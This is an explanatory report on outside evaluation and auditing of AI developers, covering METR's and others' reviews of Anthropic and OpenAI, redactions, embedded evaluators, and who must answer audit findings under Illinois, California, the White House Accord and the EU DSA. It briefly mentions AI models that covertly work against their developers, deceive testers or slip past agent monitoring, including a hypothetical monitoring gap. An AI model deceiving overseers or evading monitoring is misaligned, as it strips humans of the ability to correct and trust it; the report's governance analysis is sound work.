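Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project for any reason, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. If a fifth company had taken part, read a damning private report and left, the public report would look the same as it does now. There is no sign that this happened, but METR would have kept it confidential under the agreement. The ICRC, by contrast, may announce that its talks with a government are going badly.

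METR also allowed the companies to redact or anonymise private information about themselves. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. The companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where the details had been removed.

METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It made this admission while explaining how its need for good relationships with companies had affected its decisions. It said that it had objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. Unflattering claims may therefore have needed better evidence than flattering ones to get into the report. The omissions may also have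 been just good editing, since a careful reviewer should leave out claims it can't defend.

Perhaps for the same reason, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. That meant giving up one of the few known ways to put pressure on organisations, used in both the Wisconsin hospital ranking and INPO's grades. Readers of an industry-wide report learn that a danger exists, but they can less easily tell which company should answer for it.

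METR takes no payment for these assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. A reader who commented on the Frontier Risk Report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Companies do benefit, because they can point to an outside review when governments or customers ask about safety. But a company can usually find another reviewer, whereas METR can study OpenAI's unreleased models only if OpenAI allows it.

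The pilot had at least one lasting effect. When METR tested a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to important parts of the pilot's questionnaire. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the model, even though the four companies had accepted a report they could not veto a month earlier.

The terms of other reviews were just as uneven.

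| Review | What the company could do to the published text | Could METR tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February risk report (published in May 2026) | Veto the review or redact it | Yes, but Anthropic made none |
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Redact its own private information, or withdraw | Yes, and METR mentioned those it thought highly relevant |
| Three weeks inside OpenAI (October) | Limit it to a broad summary, and redact that | No |
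| Pace of Anthropic's research (November) | Redact any non-public information | Yes, including whether its findings depended on them |

The third arrangement is the most restrictive for readers, because they can't know whether the text once included a criticism. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future, and the second and fourth arrangements show that companies will sometimes agree to it. Anthropic did not use its veto in May, although the review criticised its report. But a reviewer who knows that the company has a veto may soften a draft to avoid one, so an unused veto doesn't show that the review was unaffected.

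### The report on the pace of Anthropic's research

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was developing better models and how much AI itself contributed. Both affect how much time the company and everyone else have to notice and respond to a new danger. Anthropic supplied internal measurements and test scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 of its staff.

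METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but was quite uncertain about this too.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic also redacted METR's detailed description of its access and its analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages of data or computing power that might stop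 research from speeding up further.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement in full. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was describing.

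This argument is serious because, if METR is right that faster research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could add to the danger. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's profits, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell why Anthropic made a particular redaction, since the same paragraph could be both a trade secret and a guide to faster research.

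METR's 2025 review offers a way to judge a developer's redactions. Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the company's report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons applied, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material mattered to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information. Anthropic added a few details to its report.

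The November redactions were much heavier and covered evidence that was very important to the conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), reports that METR repeated Anthropic's explanation but did not endorse it. METR said the public now had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. A second reviewer with access to the full text could have reduced that reliance by judging the redactions without publishing the redacted material.

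Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting any report. He also supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said Congress should want to see the full report. A subpoena would give the findings to people with power over Anthropic, whether or not the company consented. It might also make the next company less willing to let METR in, and the ICRC has long defended confidentiality because of the same concern about access.

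### A private estimate and a public one

On the same day, METR also published a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR had read both the public version and a private one that Anthropic had written for itself, so it could compare the two.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private measurements.

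Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But readers would have taken it to mean that the acceleration was safely below two, when the company was unsure. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The title of the engineers' slide about Columbia was misleading in a similar way.

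In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set itself for this kind of risk. The review came out sixteen weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic had released or built newer models by then.

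It is hard to say whether METR's criticism in May influenced the August report. METR had recommended a better staff survey and measurements that could give earlier warning, such as tracking changes in how much computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. The private August report contained at least one early indicator. But Anthropic had been monitoring the pace of its research before the May review, and had shown METR some of the results, so it may have planned to include the indicator anyway.

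McCandlish's statement did not address the criticism that the public report had understated the acceleration. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of research, including where it stood against its safety policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. To reply adequately to METR, Anthropic would need to say whether it now believes its July models crossed the threshold, and why its public wording was firmer than its private estimate.

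### Who read the full versions?

The findings of each of these reviews reached the right company. Some of Anthropic's staff discussed the February risk report with METR in a shared online channel, and two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR on the November assessment. These people clearly knew the findings well, but they may not have been able to delay a model, pay for a new monitoring system or change what the company told the public.

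Among decision-makers, McCandlish has probably come closest to showing that he knew what METR had found. He is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy. His statement discusses METR's conclusions in some detail but does not say whether he read all 100 pages. He could have written it from the public version, a briefing or his own knowledge of the research. In its comment, OpenAI said that the findings had strengthened its safeguards but did not identify anyone who had read the 61 pages.

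The redactions show that someone at Anthropic read the November report closely enough to choose what to remove. However, checking a report for trade secrets is a different job from deciding whether to act on it. The staff lawyers who drafted the Army's reply about Abu Ghraib seem to have done a similarly narrow job.

The published reviews don't show whether chief executives or directors read the full reports, received a summary or heard only that METR had visited. A company could answer this without revealing any secrets by publishing the date each of them received the full text and whether they had read it. Readers would still have to take the company's word for it, as Philadelphia Electric's directors once took its executives' word about Peach Bottom.

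## Whom can evaluators working inside AI developers tell, and who must answer?

Evaluators who spend months inside an AI developer can see whether anyone has opened their reports and whether the same faults turn up in the next model. This helps only if they can tell someone with authority over the people who ignored their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced programmes for such evaluators since September 2026. The terms known so far mostly cover what evaluators may see and publish, with much less on who must answer them. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the clearest route to senior decision-makers, because its full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it mentions no deadline for a reply.

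### What evaluators asked for

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down, and pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company. Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and people who run evaluation groups and would benefit from the conditions they were asking for.

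The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, to talk to staff one to one, and to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits. They wanted redactions to be time-limited and allowed only on a few grounds, such as intellectual property and privacy. They also asked companies to allow "prompt and unfiltered communication" with their boards. Both promptness and the lack of filtering would have mattered to the directors of the Countess of Chester Hospital. But a right to address the board does not oblige it to reply, and the signatories did not ask for a written answer or a deadline.

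Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation programmes "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about developing models. A day earlier, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it had explained that some of the gravest risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. A finding about such a model has to reach someone who can restrict its use or pause its training, because a public report months later would come too late.

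Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research group, made the most direct request for a reporting channel. Their paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends "clear escalation mechanisms", along with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In October Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The six team members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits.

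Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, whereas in the spring it could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what is missing. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer who thinks a manager is neglecting a fault can therefore also tell METR.

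METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge.
- The third adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to offend Anthropic.

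Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process refined over decades. He argues that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell was commenting from outside and his company sells security services, but the six do have to read as much material as an employee and also design their own tests. Bank examiners also have enforcement powers that METR lacks, and even those powers were not enough at Silicon Valley Bank.

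Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

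Accenture also has a joint product with Anthropic. Anthropic says the product puts Claude Code, its programming tool, at the centre of how large companies write software, with Accenture advising on the change. Accenture therefore earns more when businesses trust Claude, and a damning evaluation could reduce its sales. The open letter, published on the day Anthropic announced the partnership, would rule out evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Anthropic answers that Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI informs its approach to safety. That knowledge may make Accenture a better judge of some risks, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

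METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Anthropic said Accenture's evaluators would be able to report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. It also said exact details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The article does not mention who at Anthropic would have to respond if Accenture found a broken commitment.

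### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

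METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

Goodfire, the fourth firm, studies what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, and that the "primary audience" for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. This is probably the quickest route to a technical repair, since the people who read the findings can change the training. But if a fault can't be repaired, the researchers may not be able to stop an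 expensive training run, and somebody would have to persuade their managers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was glad that OpenAI was getting the help, wrote in thezvi that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

He also noted that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such findings concern managers' conduct, so they most need a reporting route that bypasses management. METR's remit at Anthropic does include the company's practices.

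### Who may talk to Apollo

Apollo's team may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although the team can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If other employees approach the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR story reposted as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

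Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer mentions to someone from Apollo that the software monitoring OpenAI's agents was switched off for a weekend. If the engineer is not on the authorised list, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before asking anything more. If the engineer is listed, Apollo can look for records of the gap within its agreed access. If the records prove the gap, Apollo can publish the finding without an attestation, though OpenAI can still ask for redactions. Without records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

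Requiring confirmation is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken, or may not know that a second monitoring system was running. The rule also comes closer than most of the published terms to making the company answer, since OpenAI has to confirm the information or risk a public statement that it declined. Section 10A gives American auditors similar leverage over companies and sets a deadline, but the terms Apollo has described include no time limit for an attestation.

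The engineer bears most of the risk, because Apollo can't ask for an attestation without telling OpenAI what it has heard. If only three people knew about the weekend, OpenAI may easily guess who talked. The ICRC interviews detainees in private partly to prevent this kind of exposure.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She said interviews with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. A list may also protect the employees on it, since OpenAI would find it harder to accuse them of leaking if it had authorised the conversation.

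### Three dismissals

That protection would have been useful to three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking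 company secrets, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went beyond this, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. By the company's account, then, contact with an outside group seems to have been only part of the problem.

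Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI has a reason to deny punishing people for talking to auditors. OpenAI has not described what the researchers did, though employers often say little about dismissals. Whichever account is true, other employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules are likely to avoid some that the rules allow, so an evaluator inside the company would hear less.

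The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve open dialogue between them and its staff. OpenAI responded publicly that it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the four assessors it named in November. All three former employees still regard the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

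### Who has to answer

Transluce can also take complaints to the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that disagreements over "access, redactions, or other conditions" go first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that is not enough. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings even if OpenAI redacts parts of the public report.

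This matters especially for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will test at least one, but has agreed not to publish any results about such models. If it found that one was deceiving its testers, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report, and pressure to act would have to come from the committee or OpenAI's own staff.

Transluce describes the escalation route as being for disputes about how the assessment is run. Suppose Transluce reports that one of OpenAI's tests misses a common form of deception, and the responsible team changes nothing. OpenAI would still have kept to all the terms Transluce lists. The committee would have the full report, and Transluce could presumably draw its attention to the problem. But Transluce gives no deadline for the committee to receive the report and mentions no obligation for the committee to reply. The committee could read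 the finding, accept management's assurance that the test is good enough, and take no further action.

| Term | What the open letter asks for | METR at Anthropic, in press accounts | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient of the full findings | Not specified | Not mentioned | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Direct access to the board | Yes, prompt and unfiltered | Not mentioned | Yes, through the committee |
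| Escalation | Not specified | Not mentioned, but METR can dispute redactions publicly | Contact, then executives and the committee, then the committee directly |
| Deadline for a reply | Not specified | Not mentioned | None stated |

Reuters and UA.News describe METR's publication rights in some detail, but of the four terms in the table they mention only the right to dispute redactions. Anthropic may have agreed to others that journalists didn't report. METR's staff also have desks in the building and can presumably ask to see an executive. Whether the executive listens would then depend on goodwill, which is likely to be weakest when a finding would cost the company a lot of money.

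Apollo, Goodfire and METR may have a route to OpenAI's board similar to Transluce's, because OpenAI lists "oversight and dispute resolution" among its protocols for embedded assessments. Apollo has publicly set out its right to explain the limits of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

A right to publish can press a company to act, somewhat as a deadline would. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix the problems they find before publication. If that time is fixed, the company knows how long it has to make a repair. But the pressure disappears if the finding concerns an internal model that the evaluator can't write about, or if the company can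 redact the evidence that would make readers take the finding seriously.

### Secrets and missing standards

Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since details of how a developer trained a model could help a rival copy it and do the developer real damage. But the same details may explain why the model deceives people, so an evaluator who leaves them out gives readers a weaker case.

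Concern that rivals will learn trade secrets is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see or whom they can tell inside the company. A company's board can read its trade secrets without revealing them to competitors. Every additional person who knows a secret can leak it, but METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware, and Transluce's will use devices that OpenAI provides on site. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff in advance for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

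Critics object to the extent of OpenAI's control. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

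OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. No agreed standard binds developers yet, but OpenAI had proposals to work from. The AI Evaluator Forum had published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that Transluce will use to document the terms of its pilot, and a month before OpenAI's announcement METR had proposed private staff interviews and timely publication. Anthropic has many of the same secrets and competitors, and it gave METR broader access without waiting for a standard. It gave that access to only one evaluator, though, and its heavy redactions to METR's November report show that good access does not guarantee an informative public account.

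OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how OpenAI's test results inform its decisions to release models, so Transluce could begin to examine whether such findings carry weight in those decisions, which Apollo doubted. The two have not yet settled the details.

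## Who inside an AI developer must receive and answer an audit report?

An outside auditor's report can reach an AI developer without anyone there having to reply. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, but they can give the report to any employee and leave its recommendations unanswered. Under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's board, with no deadline for a reply. The European Union's law on large online platforms gives a platform one month to answer its auditor's recommendations in writing and requires it to justify any that it rejects.

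### Bodies that could receive a report

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than most recipients of confidential reports. In September 2024, OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general obtained in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

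But a briefing from company leaders gives the committee the leaders' view of the tests. The directors of the Countess of Chester Hospital also relied on a briefing. Transluce's full findings will give the committee a second source, though only on the tests Transluce reviews.

Anthropic has a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust, created in 2023, can elect and remove some of the directors, and Anthropic designed it to choose a majority eventually. The trustees could therefore replace directors who ignored a serious finding, but only if they learned of it. In a 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to share its report on a model's dangerous capabilities, with any outside feedback, with both the board and the Trust before going ahead. That promise is useful, but a company can rewrite its own policy, and audit laws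 could make such a duty harder to drop.

### Illinois requires the audit but not an answer

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Its audit rules apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework, a written plan for managing catastrophic risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

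The developer will have to show auditors everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although it can make them read on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It can't make their fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Lawyers could argue about whether the rule on financial interests would exclude Accenture, which has a joint product with Anthropic.

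The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the rules, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The Act does not require any particular officer or director to receive the report, or anyone to answer its recommendations. A compliance manager could send out the redacted copy on time, file the original and tell nobody else. The company would have met all its duties concerning the report, though it might still be breaking the rules the auditor had checked.

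State officials may not learn much more than the public. The law gives them no explicit right to the full text of an audit report, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to hold one sometimes, perhaps because a company volunteered it or a court ordered its disclosure.

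The same Act gives employees' complaints a much better reporting channel than audit findings. A large developer must let staff who work on serious safety incidents report dangers anonymously. Each month, it must update the person who complained on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the complaints and its responses with its officers and directors, though anyone accused of wrongdoing does not receive the complaint against them. If legislators had applied the same rules to audit findings, the board would hear of each one within about three months, along with management's response.

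The Act also protects these employees from retaliation if they report a danger to state or federal authorities, their superiors or certain colleagues, but it does not list outside auditors. Other laws may protect an engineer who speaks to an auditor, but after OpenAI dismissed three researchers, some engineers may want that protection in writing before they talk.

### Weaker rules in California, New York and Europe

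California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Each designated auditor must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require it to tell them what it found at any company.

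A developer could still have a reason to commission an audit under SB 813. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The law does not mention whether the developer acted on the findings. This would suit a company that wanted the audit mainly as proof of diligence, although the other side's lawyers would presumably ask what it had done about the findings.

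From 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will allow only auditors on a state register to carry out the audits it covers, and the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct. The auditor must give "the auditee" a signed and dated report, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The date will help anyone who later has to establish what the company had been told and when. But "the auditee" is a whole company, and the summary does not mention a duty to send the report to its directors.

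New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). More audit laws may follow. DLA Piper notes that two members of Congress have circulated a draft federal bill that would make large developers hire licensed auditors, and that Virginia has told officials to study a similar system.

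The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to naming the right recipient. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether their processes for managing the gravest risks are adequate, as Gomez and colleagues explain. The results must go to the company's board or an equivalent body. The company chooses who does the assessment, so the board might hear only from the company's own staff.

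### The Accord sends reports to the board

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Each company also promised to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from everyone doing this work and ensure that the company corrected any problems they found.

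Of the American rules, only the Accord makes a single committee responsible for both receiving an outside auditor's report and ensuring that problems are fixed. But the Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It does not specify whether the committee receives the full report or a summary, set a deadline for fixing problems, or require the committee to reply to the auditor. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is also no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose an audit that was unlikely to find much.

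The internal team is also supposed to make sure the company fixes problems. The committee might assume the team has checked a fix, while the team assumes the committee is satisfied.

Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls the Accord a "voluntary accord", and the president called the approach "self-policing". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to put the steps into law as the technology develops. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, which would be an early chance to propose such a law.

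### A month to answer in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms and search engines, and does not regulate how companies train AI models. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under Article 37, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor also recommends specific measures and a timeframe for them.

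The platform then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken to correct the fault. It sends the audit and the implementation report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publishes both within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential material from the public versions, but the regulators receive the full versions.

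Article 37 of the DSA has one advantage over the Accord because it lets a platform disagree with its auditor. Under the Accord, a board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes every issue, so a manager who thinks a finding is wrong would have to argue in private that it isn't an issue. Under the DSA, the platform's reasons for disagreeing go to the regulators and, apart from confidential material, to the public.

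The DSA requires platforms to have a compliance department that supervises the audit and whose head reports directly to the company's management body. Directors will therefore probably hear about a serious finding, but perhaps in the department's words, because the DSA does not require the auditor to deliver its report to the board.

| Rule | Must the company have an outside audit? | Who receives the report | What the recipient must do |
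|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | Publish and send redacted copies within 30 days; no duty to answer |
| California SB 813 | No | No recipient specified | Nothing specified |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | "The auditee" | No duty to answer in the legislative summary |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
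| EU code of practice (voluntary) | No, the company chooses who assesses its processes | The board or an equivalent body | Oversee the gravest risks |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Yes, with no stated frequency | An independent committee of the board | Ensure that the company fixes the issues; no deadline |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, yearly | The platform, then regulators | Answer recommendations within a month and justify any rejection |

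### One finding under three procedures

Suppose a developer has promised in its framework to monitor every AI agent its staff use. In March 2028 an auditor finds that the monitoring software has missed a third of the agents since November. The head of the monitoring team knows about the gap and considers it minor.

In Illinois the auditor would call this a material deviation and recommend that the developer extend the monitoring. The report might go to the company's lawyers, who would probably redact the details. They would have some justification, because a thief who knew which agents were unmonitored could exploit the gap. The public and the state might then read that the auditor found a deviation in "internal monitoring", with a note that the rest was redacted for cybersecurity reasons.

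The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, so even a heavily redacted report could start an investigation. But the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the audit rules cover. If the attorney general did not pursue the matter, the finding could stay with the lawyers until the next audit, a year later.

The Act would treat the gap as a critical safety incident if a model had caused it by deceiving the developer, outside a test and in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The developer would then have to tell the state within 72 hours. A gap caused by careless engineers would not meet that definition, even though it could leave just as many agents unwatched.

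Under the Accord, the auditor's report would go to the board committee. A director who read that nobody had monitored a third of the agents for four months would probably ask why. Sending the report to the committee is therefore much better than letting it stop with the company's lawyers. But the committee might receive only a two-page summary that described the finding as "opportunities to extend monitoring coverage". Or the head of monitoring might tell the directors that a repair was under way, and they might not ask again. No outsider would have a right to know which of these had happened.

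If Article 37 applied, the auditor might recommend monitoring every agent by 1 May. The developer would have to accept the recommendation within a month or explain to regulators why a third of its agents did not need monitoring. Arguing in writing that the gap was minor would be embarrassing, and regulators could test the argument.

The developer could still reply to the finding without fixing the problem. James Everett of Philadelphia Electric sent INPO a prompt and detailed reply about Peach Bottom, but the plant's operators continued to sleep on duty. The developer could likewise accept the recommendation, miss the 1 May deadline and wait for the next audit. The regulators could demand an explanation sooner, but only if one of their staff had read the reply and noted the deadline.

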